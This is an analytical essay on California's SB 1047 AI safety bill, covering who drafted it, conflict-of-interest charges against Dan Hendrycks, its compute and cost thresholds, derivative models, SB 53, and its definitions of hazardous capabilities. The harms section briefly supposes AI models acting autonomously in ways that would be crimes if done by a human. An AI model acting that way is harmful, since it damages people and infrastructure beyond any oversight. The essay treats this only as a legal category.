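The best-known claim about who wrote SB 1047 comes from Dean W. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which Pirate Wires published in the summer of 2024. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, wrote that CAIS and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name" and called Hendrycks its intellectual driving force.

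Ball referred readers to an earlier article for the full story, Brandon Gorrell's piece for Pirate Wires of 19 July 2024, which had already used the phrase "in all but name" about the Action Fund. Gorrell supported that description mainly with Calvin's podcast interview. He added that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defence of the provisions shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, and had testified for it on 2 July. Those facts show that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it, as one would expect from the head of a sponsoring organisation, but they don't show who wrote it.

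Calvin's interview also contains an answer to the claim. The host asked him whether "the author" meant Wiener. Calvin said it did, and explained that the sponsors had given technical advice while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Gorrell printed a version of this answer and wondered whether the difference was only "semantics". Ball, who was also a guest on the episode, quoted Calvin's remarks from it about the founding of the Action Fund but left this answer out.

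An Ars Technica story of 29 July 2024, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), makes a stronger version of the claim. It gives Hendrycks sole credit, calling him the bill's "original drafter", but cites no source. The closest it comes is a quotation from Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup and an opponent of the bill, who said that non-profit groups "like Dan Hendrycks' Center for AI Safety" had originally drafted it. Jeffries was describing organisations, and nothing in the story suggests that he had seen them draft the bill. By November, Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, was crediting Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" the bill. She gave no source either, but her claim is more modest and easier to believe.

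Of the people who have spoken in detail about the drafting, Calvin is the best placed to know, because he worked on the bill. He told 80,000 Hours that the three sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He said that some legislators leave the details to their staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was deeply involved and wanted to understand and agree with every approach. Calvin had a reason to emphasize Wiener's role, since a bill that looked like the work of a lobby would have been harder to pass. But he did not play down his own side's part. On *Cognitive Revolution* he spoke of definitions that needed to match "our clear intent", which suggests that he helped write them.

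Wiener's own statements are less specific. On *Scaling Laws* he said "we put 1047 together" without explaining who "we" were. The New York Times reported that he said he created the bill with input from CAIS's lobbying arm. He told Piper that he had rejected two tougher options, a licence for AI developers and strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. If so, he was making the main policy choices, though a senator will rarely tell a reporter that somebody else wrote his bill.

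Alexander supported the bill, yet he gives the sponsors more credit than Wiener does, writing that SB 1047 "owes much of its specifics and support" to them. Apart from the story of his former girlfriend, he relied on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, and he was guessing when he "imagined" that CAIS had provided technical expertise. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that Wiener had written the bill and then revised it in consultation with "pretty much every faction of the AI community". Aaronson mentioned this in passing while endorsing the bill, and he may only have meant that Wiener was its author in the Californian sense.

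SB 294 is better evidence than most of these statements. It already had a compute threshold, safety tests, liability, checks on cloud customers and CalCompute. Calvin says Wiener recruited his sponsors after publishing it. If so, the structure of SB 1047 predates their sponsorship. CAIS could have advised Wiener informally before September 2023, since he contacted it before the Action Fund existed, but his office did not name CAIS at the time. Critics seldom asked who drafted SB 294, and nobody seems to have answered publicly.

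Another clue is that, according to Ball's own article, CAIS had proposed strict regulation in early 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26, a thousand times higher. CAIS may have accepted the higher figure because it wanted a bill that could pass. Even so, the bill Wiener introduced was much milder than the one CAIS apparently preferred.

Most likely, Wiener and his staff settled the outline in 2023, the sponsors (particularly the Action Fund) then proposed much of the technical detail, and Wiener decided what to include. The Legislative Counsel would then have put the result into statutory form. It is not known who wrote the first full draft, and only the drafts or the emails about them could settle the question. If the Action Fund did write it, that would be fairly normal for a sponsor in Sacramento. Ball's more serious complaint was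 that Wiener had taken advice from too few people.

### Whether Wiener consulted too narrowly

Ball compared Wiener's method with the US Senate's. From the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a series of "Insight Forums" on AI. More than 150 people took part, from universities, startups, venture capital, large technology companies, teachers' and writers' unions and the civil rights organisation NAACP. Participants included both Max Tegmark of MIT, who fears that AI could end in catastrophe, and Ng, who does not. In May 2024 the Senate's AI working group published a report that, in Ball's summary, largely advised against rushing into onerous regulation of models. Ball thought the process had calmed Washington down, but that Sacramento had an "ideological monoculture".

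He attributed Wiener's choice of advisers partly to older ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious threat. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, had given CAIS nearly $10 million. It had also given about $5 million to groups that want more housing built, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. The grants show that Wiener's housing allies and the AI safety groups shared a funder. They are weak evidence about his views on AI, because Wiener had his own reasons to like housing groups, and a donor can support two causes without using one to advance the other.

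Schumer invited critics to the forums before anyone had drafted a text, while Wiener mostly waited for them to answer a message, and the people who answered already cared a great deal about catastrophic risk. The comparison is not quite fair to Wiener, because Schumer was gathering views on a whole field and had no bill to pass. Wiener had also published an outline, and any organisation in California could comment on it and later testify at the hearings on the full bill. The forums ended in a report, so they don't show that wide consultation leads to a better law.

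Ball and Wiener agree more about the facts here than their tone suggests. Ball wrote that legislators had turned to the AI safety groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". Wiener said that he had asked the other side and heard almost nothing. But Ball thought Wiener should have looked harder for other views, while Wiener thought a published text and a direct invitation were enough.

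The endorsements in the February 2024 release show how far the bill's support reached when he introduced it:

| Group | People quoted | What they stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Legislation "with real teeth"; testing of systems above a certain capability |
| San Francisco startups | Evan Conrad of the San Francisco Compute Company; Eric Ries of Answer.AI | Support for research and startups; precautions for large laboratories only |
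| National security | Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general; Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense | Continuity with Biden's order; protection of AI systems from theft |
| Sponsors | Sneha Revanur, Nathan Calvin, Teri Olle | Guardrails for future generations; industry best practice; public computing |

This range is wider than Ball's description of a closed circle suggests. Shanahan had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Weber had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. According to Wiener's office, Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited researchers in machine learning.

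The release lists people who approved of the bill, but none of them, apart from the sponsors, said that Wiener had asked for their advice. Bengio came closest when he called the bill a major step towards requirements he had "recommended to legislators", but he didn't say which legislators. The list includes no major AI developer, venture capitalist, trade union or former critic of the bill. Conrad and Ries could not speak for startups in general. Jeremy Howard, who founded Answer.AI with Ries, became one of the bill's sharper opponents and told the New York Times that it would concentrate power in a few corporations.

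By the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in support. After a later floor vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office released a statement in which Calvin credited "months of constructive engagement" with industry, academics and open-source developers. Most of the documented engagement took place after February 2024. On the evidence so far, Ball's charge is fair for the period when Wiener chose the basic design, although Wiener seems to have tried to reach more people than Ball acknowledged. The charge is much weaker for the months that followed.

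### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Gorrell's article of 19 July 2024 mainly argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from SB 1047. Three days earlier, the company Gray Swan had announced its public launch. It sold AI safety tools, the first of which were Shade and Cygnet, and its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". By then SB 1047 required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks had helped write a law that would create customers for his own company, and that Gray Swan might come to set the standards by which the state judged a model safe.

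Hendrycks replied on X that the audits in the bill were the kind an accounting firm such as PwC might do. An auditor would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. He also said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer these audits and that he was not involved in any such work there. Gorrell was not satisfied, and wrote that an auditor would need test results, which a developer might buy a tool like Shade to produce.

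Gorrell had the stronger argument in this exchange. A law that makes companies test their models will increase demand for testing tools, whoever does the audits. But the market would have been small, because Wiener's office expected the duties to fall on a "handful" of very large developers, which could build many of their tools themselves. Wiener's February announcement mentioned safety testing and cybersecurity but not outside auditors, which makes it less likely that anyone had designed the original bill around an auditing business. Gorrell had to correct his article, which had first said that the new state office would designate the auditors.

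On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company also said that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor, and had a business model that did not depend on the bill. Alexander later valued the equity Hendrycks gave up at about $20 million, but that figure is not in Gray Swan's statement and is hard to verify for a company that had just launched.

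Hendrycks divested from Gray Swan before the Legislature's final votes, and giving up a founder's stake is strong evidence that he cared more about the bill than about the profits. In the preceding months, however, he had held the stake while promoting the bill. Ball wrote that Hendrycks had co-founded the company "while drafting SB 1047", but gave no date for either. If Gray Swan began after February 2024, the stake could have affected only his work on amendments and his campaigning. Nobody has pointed to a provision that Hendrycks wrote or changed to suit the company.

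Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though this connection drew less attention. xAI was building large models and so might have had to obey the bill. According to Goldman, xAI paid him one dollar a year, and he held no equity in it.

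## Which AI models SB 1047 would cover

SB 294, as preserved in the legislative database LegiPlex, would have applied to models developed with an amount of computation "above a level to be specified". SB 1047 set a numerical threshold in the bill itself, as Wiener had told TIME he preferred. It gave its new state office no power to change the threshold, so raising it would have taken another law. Unlike SB 294, it also included a test based on how well a model performs.

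### The definition of a covered model

SB 1047 put its safety duties on the developers of "covered models". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which is the bill as Wiener introduced it, defines the term in section 22602(f). A model could qualify in any of three ways:

- **Compute:** its developer trained it with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024".
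- **Performance:** it "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks people commonly use to measure the leading foundation models, judged by the industry's best practices and by the relevant standard-setting bodies.
- **General capability:** it falls "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but otherwise has similar general capability.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and a foundation model is a large model developers can adapt to many uses. AI chips perform two kinds of arithmetic, integer and floating-point operations, and counting both prevents a developer from staying under the limit by switching between them. The definition omits some details developers would need, such as whether abandoned training runs count towards the total.

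The number matches the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, above which developers had to report their models to the federal government. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on compute thresholds, lists that rule as revoked because the whole order was revoked in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which is above the European threshold but about a fifth of SB 1047's.

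The words "in 2024" could refer to the date of training or set a standard of quality. Under the first reading, the compute test would have covered only models trained that year. It would have missed every model trained under the new law, because the bill had no urgency clause and could not have taken effect before January 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and broadly supported the bill, took the second reading in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. He described a covered model as one trained with 10^26 operations, or one that performs at least as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024.

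The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April 2024 hearing noted that "in 2024" should have been removed in an earlier round of amendments and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. This explains why the phrase was still in the March version, but the drafters may well have had a reason for including it in February. Removing it fixed the compute test but made the performance test vaguer. Algorithms improve each year, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should outperform one trained with 10^26 in 2024. Without a date, a developer can't tell which of them to compare its own model with.

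A more immediate problem with the performance test was that no one had yet reached 10^26 operations, as Mowshowitz noted in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* in February 2024, so there were no scores to match. A developer would have had to estimate from smaller models how well such a model would perform. Epoch AI has tried a similar calculation in reverse, estimating training compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors of that size, a model that seems to perform like one trained with 10^26 operations could easily belong on either side of the threshold.

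The general capability test was probably meant to catch a developer whose model did badly on one benchmark, by accident or on purpose, but was otherwise as good as a covered model. Dean W. Ball, who later wrote the Pirate Wires article about the bill's backers, found this part "a bit baffling". *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional within days of the bill's introduction, pointed out that the bill does not define the "relevant threshold" or specify what a model must be "similar" to. Ball thought this might be sloppy drafting, but feared that an official could apply the test to any general-purpose model. That reading is a stretch because it would make the compute and performance tests pointless, but the wording does not rule it out.

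### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends mainly on the speed and price of the chips. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is a reasonable figure for the leading AI chips of 2024. (Their advertised speeds are higher, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.) The sum is then:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
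- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 an hour = about $140 million

A developer with 25,000 such chips would need almost four months. The sum leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of data.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its February 2024 release that training a model at the threshold would cost "over $100,000,000" and described such a model as well ahead of every existing system. The illustration supports the cost estimate, but only narrowly. The same run would cost about $97 million if the chips rented for $1.40 an hour, or about $69 million if they were twice as fast at the original price. Prices per operation have fallen for decades, so the estimate was bound to go out of date.

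The definition contained no dollar figure. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million would have been covered, regardless of what the press release said about cost. The supporters' campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, made this less clear by describing models above 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities", then saying that "these models" would cost over $100 million. A model that qualified through its performance might have cost far less.

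Wiener later added a cost threshold to the bill. In the final version, the training also had to cost more than $100 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee answered critics by noting that the threshold was now "baked into the definition" and that only the Legislature could change it. The dispute about scope continued, and Newsom raised concerns about which models the bill covered when he vetoed it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

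### Derivative models and developers

Under the bill, a derivative model was "a derivative of another artificial intelligence model", including a modified or unmodified copy of a model and a combination of a model with other software. An "entirely independently trained" model was not derivative. The bill's main duties before training applied only to covered models that were not derivative. The original developer also had to guard against dangerous uses of its model's derivatives.

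Taken literally, the definition of a derivative model covers the product that the public uses, even if the same company trained the original. The company makes an unmodified copy when it copies the finished model onto its servers, and it combines the model with other software when it adds a chat window and a search tool. The drafters seem to have anticipated that companies could use this to avoid the duties that apply before release, because they placed those duties on the developer of the "nonderivative version".

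The bill defines a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. It excludes cloud and infrastructure platforms, computing clusters, end users, and application developers "using sourced models". "Person" includes individuals, companies of every kind, and any other nongovernmental organisation, so a government laboratory that trained its own frontier model would apparently have had no obligations as a developer.

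Under this definition, one model could have several developers. If a startup trains a model and a larger company buys it, the startup created it and the buyer owns it, so both fit the wording. The drafters later narrowed the term. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), by August 2024 a developer was whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, by training or fine-tuning above the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

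### Four hard cases

A model trained in 2026 with far fewer than 10^26 operations might match the best model that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. It would not meet the compute test, but under Mowshowitz's later reading, in which the standard stays at the 2024 level, it would meet the performance test and be covered.

Such a company is plausible. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of whether Brazil and Mexico could afford their own models, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. At the prices in the illustration above, that much compute would cost around $4 million. On one comparison site, DeepSeek-V3 scored within about ten percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 would probably not have been covered, because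 GPT-4o was also below the threshold. But it scored close to a model trained with more than ten times as much compute, and later developers could expect to do better.

Whether the law should cover the cheap model depends on the law's purpose. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, which favours a fixed standard. But a fixed standard covers more ordinary models each year, and both of Wiener's bills were supposed to regulate the frontier. The compute test alone may instead cover too few models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on compute thresholds, warns that definitions based on training compute may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it.

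If a company takes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly on medical records, the result is both a covered model and a derivative one. The company is exempt from the main duties, but a few smaller ones, such as reporting safety incidents, have no exception for derivative models. It makes sense for the original developer to carry the main duties, because it did most of the training and knows the model best.

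The exemption for derivative models works less well if the original model was not covered. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If another company fine-tuned a model of that size until it performed like one trained with 10^26, the new model would pass the performance test but still be derivative. Meta would have no duties for an original below the threshold, and the other company would be exempt from the main duties, so nobody would have to assess the new model before training. A developer could also train an existing model with another 10^27 operations and argue that the result was a modified copy. The later definition of a developer helped to close this gap by including large-scale fine-tuning.

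*Beyond Training* cites four ways, listed by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or let the model do much more computation when it answers questions. The performance test in SB 1047 was a good response to the last method. The other three start from existing models, so a developer using them could at least try to claim the exception for derivatives.

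Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder still to classify. The new model is not a copy, but its training depends partly on the stronger model. Mowshowitz thought almost all open models were derivatives, and he counted distilled models among them. A court that read the bill strictly might have disagreed about distilled models, because both of the bill's examples of a derivative contain the original model.

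The bill's treatment of narrow models is much clearer. It defines an AI model, in part, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a law firm's note from the week after the introduction, observed that this definition covers more than generative AI. The compute test applies to all such systems, so a weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been covered even if it could only forecast rain. Its developer could easily have shown that it was safe, but would still have had to complete the paperwork.

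This was unlikely in practice. When Epoch AI searched for very large models in mid-2025, it found no publicly disclosed audio, biology or game-playing model even at 10^25 operations. A more serious problem was that the definition could miss a small biology model, which might be dangerous with far less compute. Such a model would escape the performance test because it would do badly on benchmarks for general-purpose models. Mowshowitz wondered why the drafters had not limited the definition to foundation models, which would have excluded the weather model but still missed the small biology model.

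A startup that rents access to a frontier model and sells a legal research tool is an application developer using a sourced model, so it is not a developer under the bill. If it also fine-tunes the model, it probably keeps this protection as long as it sells an application. If it sells the fine-tuned model itself, it looks more like a developer, since it has created something and may own it, but the model is still derivative. The bill posed little direct risk to such startups, but it could have hurt them indirectly if the developers they relied on had stopped publishing their models.

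### The objection about small developers

Ball's main objection was that the bill would reach startups that train their own models, however little they spent. He accepted that only companies with a great deal of money could reach 10^26 operations in 2024, and he doubted that the threshold would catch even GPT-4. But the performance test applied "regardless of the compute budget". Open-source developers compete on efficiency, and Ball wrote that almost every week new open models were matching or beating GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. He expected open models to match the models of 2024 in the same way, which would bring small developers under the bill.

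Wiener's office was inconsistent about whether the bill would cover startups. Near the top of its February release, it said that the duties would not apply to startups "developing less potent models". Further down, it said that the bill "creates no new obligations for startups". The first statement is roughly right, but the second is wrong for a startup with a very capable model, because the definition does not consider a company's size.

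Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* was partly a reply to Ball. Mowshowitz thought the definition was "clearly intended" for frontier models, and that at most three existing models might qualify: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps Anthropic's Claude. He thought no open model came close to qualifying. Mistral and Meta, "not small start-ups", might have to worry later, but only because they were trying to compete with the leaders. He saw little burden for anyone else.

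Mowshowitz's best argument was about models that had fallen behind the frontier. A developer could certify a covered model as safe before training if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than another model that already had such a certification. He concluded that once somebody released a substantially better model, the developers of weaker models could all certify theirs this way.

This answers much of the objection, but it assumes that the better model is itself certified as safe. If the leading developers could not certify their models because those models might help someone cause mass casualties, a small developer could not rely on them. It would need another basis, such as a comparison with a model outside the definition that obviously lacked dangerous abilities. The easy route was therefore most likely to fail when frontier models were dangerous. That is defensible as safety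 policy, but it would have done little to reassure a startup whose model was two years behind.

In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball argued that open models would eventually match GPT-4 as compute, data and training methods improved. He also objected to grouping Mistral, a French startup less than a year old, with Meta. Meta had more than 60,000 employees, and Ball was almost certain that Mistral had fewer than 50. He was willing to accept Mowshowitz's view that derivative models were exempt, though he was unsure whether someone who fine-tuned Meta's Llama "entirely independently" of Meta had made a derivative. He added that the exemption would help little if the bill made it impractical to publish the foundation models.

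Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed partly about how to read a law. Ball assumed that officials could enforce SB 1047 more or less as written, though he expected a court to narrow its broad definition of artificial intelligence. Mowshowitz expected courts and officials to apply common sense.

Ball read the text more accurately. Under a fixed 2024 standard, the number of covered models could only grow, and many of the additions would come from smaller companies. Mowshowitz was right about the models that existed in February 2024, and he conceded that open models might qualify in future. He was confident largely because he expected the frontier to keep moving and certifications to be easy to get for models behind it. The $100 million cost requirement that Wiener later accepted directly addressed the problem Ball had identified, since it excluded cheap models however well they performed. It also removed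 the protection the performance test had offered against cheap but dangerous models.

### SB 53 and the models now above 10^26

Wiener kept the compute threshold for SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the July 2025 version set it at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and had no dollar threshold. Later that month, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a dollar threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, but based it on a company's revenue instead of a model's cost. To qualify as a "large developer", a company would need $100 million in annual revenue as well as a model above the compute threshold.

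The signed law, SB 53, raised the figure to $500 million. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded that amount in the previous year. A revenue threshold protects small companies more reliably than a training-cost threshold, because a startup can have an expensive model and hardly any income. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

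SB 53 therefore settles the small-developer dispute mostly in Ball's favour. But the Legislature acknowledged, in a finding in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

In 2024, every known model was below the threshold. The first to cross it, in Epoch AI's data, was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 after a training run of about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only one other model above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called that estimate speculative. More models may have crossed it, because Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

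There is no firm count for late 2026, but in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count each new training run once, so they leave out the fine-tuned versions that SB 1047 would have called derivative. The largest run in Epoch AI's current summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

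Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates.

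## Which harms counted

A model could be covered by SB 1047 without being dangerous. What its developer had to do depended largely on whether the developer could rule out a "hazardous capability", which section 22602(n) of the California Legislature's introduced text defines as the ability to enable any of four kinds of harm:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
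- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage from an AI model that acts autonomously in ways that would break California's Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's term for these is "critical harms." A critical harm is an event, whereas a model can have a hazardous capability that nobody ever uses.

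The weapons item has no dollar figure, and the bill does not define "mass casualties". The item also leaves out property damage. If terrorists contaminated a port with radioactive material and everyone escaped, the cost of closing the port would not count under this item. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis quoted a letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Wiener to add property damage.

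The cyberattack item has the opposite gap, because it counts financial damage but leaves out deaths. An attack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients might cause less than $500 million in damage. However, the bill defines critical infrastructure broadly, to include any physical or virtual system whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state.

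The third item relies on criminal law, where guilt often depends on intent. Wiping a bank's records deliberately is a crime, but doing it by mistake probably is not. The February text does not specify whether to compare an AI model with a person who acts deliberately or one who makes a mistake.

Wiener later changed both items to include mass casualties, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. Autonomous conduct counted only if a human who did the same thing "with the requisite mental state" would be committing a serious or violent felony. The weapons item still did not cover property damage.

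### How much the model had to contribute

A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm "would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Without this clause, the definition could have covered any model that a criminal found useful. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still called the designation unreasonable because developers could be held liable for what other people did with their models.

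Commenters on Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* had a similar argument. One pointed out that chainsaw makers do not have to show that nobody will misuse a chainsaw. Another replied that the law does restrict bazookas, and that the bill offered a way to tell which of the two a given model resembled. The second commenter had the better argument, because the clause's test is how much a model adds to a criminal's abilities, and most products add very little.

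Under the other important clause, a capability counts even if it appears only after outside experts have fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. Users who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards, so a test of the unmodified model could miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. The bill's definition of a posttraining modification also includes giving a model new tools or data and combining it with other software.

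The bill sets no limit on the amount of extra training, so almost any model might become dangerous if somebody spent enough on it. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* reports that one critic, Nick Moran, likened the rule to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in them. Mowshowitz replied that if a very small amount of fine-tuning on weapons manuals produced a weapons expert, the original developer had done most of the work of creating it. He accepted the comparison for fine-tuning that cost about as much as the original training. A cap relative to the original training would have fixed most of the problem. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested 25 percent of the original compute and cost, possibly counting only methods that researchers would develop within two years.

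### Cases near the line

A model that only repeats textbook chemistry, even about a poison, would probably not have a hazardous capability, because an attacker could find the same information in a library. Alexander read the bill this way in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, writing that sending a user to Wikipedia's page on uranium would not count. The answer changes if the model also works out why an attempt failed and how to correct it, which a textbook can't do. Such help might turn a failed attack into a successful one.

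The introduced text had no express exception for public information. A later version excluded harms from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere. A reader replying to *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, noticed that this exception did not cover public information that only a specialist would know how to find. Some advanced chemistry fits that description, so the exception was narrower than many of the bill's supporters believed.

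A $400 million cyberattack falls below the threshold for a critical harm under the second item. But it would be good evidence of a hazardous capability, because that definition depends on what a model could enable, and a model that made a $400 million attack possible could probably have made a larger one possible too.

A developer would find it much harder to make this judgment before an attack. The Future of Life Institute called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and said it would be extremely difficult to assess in early testing. The same malicious code might do $5 million of damage at one company and $5 billion across a power grid. The institute wanted to remove the figure for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it but adjust it for inflation. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in 2024 dollars.

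Modest help to a skilled attacker is harder to classify, because the bill does not specify for whom the harm must be more difficult. A foreign intelligence service that could already disable a power grid might save a few weeks by using a model, but the attack would hardly be "significantly more difficult" without it. If the same model enabled a less experienced group to disable the grid, the model would clearly meet the test. A cautious developer would have to consider both kinds of attacker. *Thoughts on SB 1047* proposed a more precise test of whether a model more than doubled the speed of competent hacking teams.

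The AI researcher Quintin Pope feared that a model would meet the definition even if it gave criminals only trivial help. In an objection that Mowshowitz quotes, he started from an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion for the damage from internet crime in 2023. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, they would cause about $625 million of damage with it each year, and Pope thought the bill would effectively ban that model even if it had not increased the damage at all. This misreads the definition, because ordinary online fraud is not an attack on critical infrastructure, and a model that adds nothing to the damage does not make the crime significantly easier. Pope's argument holds only if a court reads the fourth item very broadly.

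The last case is a harm that another covered model could equally have enabled. Such a harm still counts, because the clause compares it with a world that has no access to "a covered model", meaning any covered model. This sensibly prevents two companies that sell equally dangerous models from each dismissing the harm by pointing to the other's model.

The same wording becomes a problem once covered models are in everyday use, because many offices and criminals would then find all their work harder without one. Mowshowitz gave the example of a model handling payroll so well that its user can afford to hire a bomb-maker. He wanted to compare each model with other covered models "known to be safe", so that a developer would be responsible only for the additional danger. *Thoughts on SB 1047* called this a reasonable but relatively unimportant improvement. It would have mattered more as covered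 models became common.

The definition could also be too narrow. If a small biology model outside the bill's scope gave the same help with a weapon as a frontier model, causing the harm would not be significantly more difficult without a covered model. On a literal reading, the frontier model would then have no hazardous capability, at least for that weapon.

### Propaganda and lost jobs

SB 294 listed cybercrime, biological weapon design, large-scale social engineering and propaganda among the malicious uses of AI. SB 1047 kept cybercrime and biological weapons, but limited cybercrime to severe attacks on infrastructure and added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It omitted social engineering and propaganda. It also dropped SB 294's separate aim of addressing inequality and job losses, but kept CalCompute, which was meant to spread access to AI.

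Social engineering could still matter as a method. If a model tricked a power company's staff into revealing their passwords, and attackers used them to do $500 million of damage to the grid, the second item would apply. Propaganda could count only under the fourth item, and only in an extreme case. Mowshowitz suggested that "a very large riot" might qualify. Job losses would not count even under the fourth item, because unemployment is not normally a threat to "public safety and security".

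Wiener does not appear to have explained these omissions publicly. His office's February release lists risks to critical infrastructure, novel biological weapons and cyberattacks, but does not mention that his earlier bill had gone further. It quotes Bengio's warning that advanced AI could threaten democracies, although none of the four items on SB 1047's list covers elections. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which broadly supported the bill, included election interference in its own list of hazardous capabilities, for models that made it about five times cheaper to swing votes in American elections.

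The most likely explanation is that the drafters followed President Biden's executive order. The first three items closely match the three dangers that Calvin said he took from it. Covering propaganda would also have been legally risky, because the First Amendment protects much political speech, including false speech. And a developer can't test a model for its effect on unemployment the way it can test for help with a weapon. These are inferences, and the drafters may simply have wanted to keep the bill narrow.

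### Catastrophes and present harms

Critics objected that Wiener had chosen speculative dangers over harms people were already suffering. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April, Ball called the bill's scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He described models that autonomously broke the law and caused "tens of millions" of dollars in damage, though the bill's figure was $500 million. Chamber of Progress told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality.

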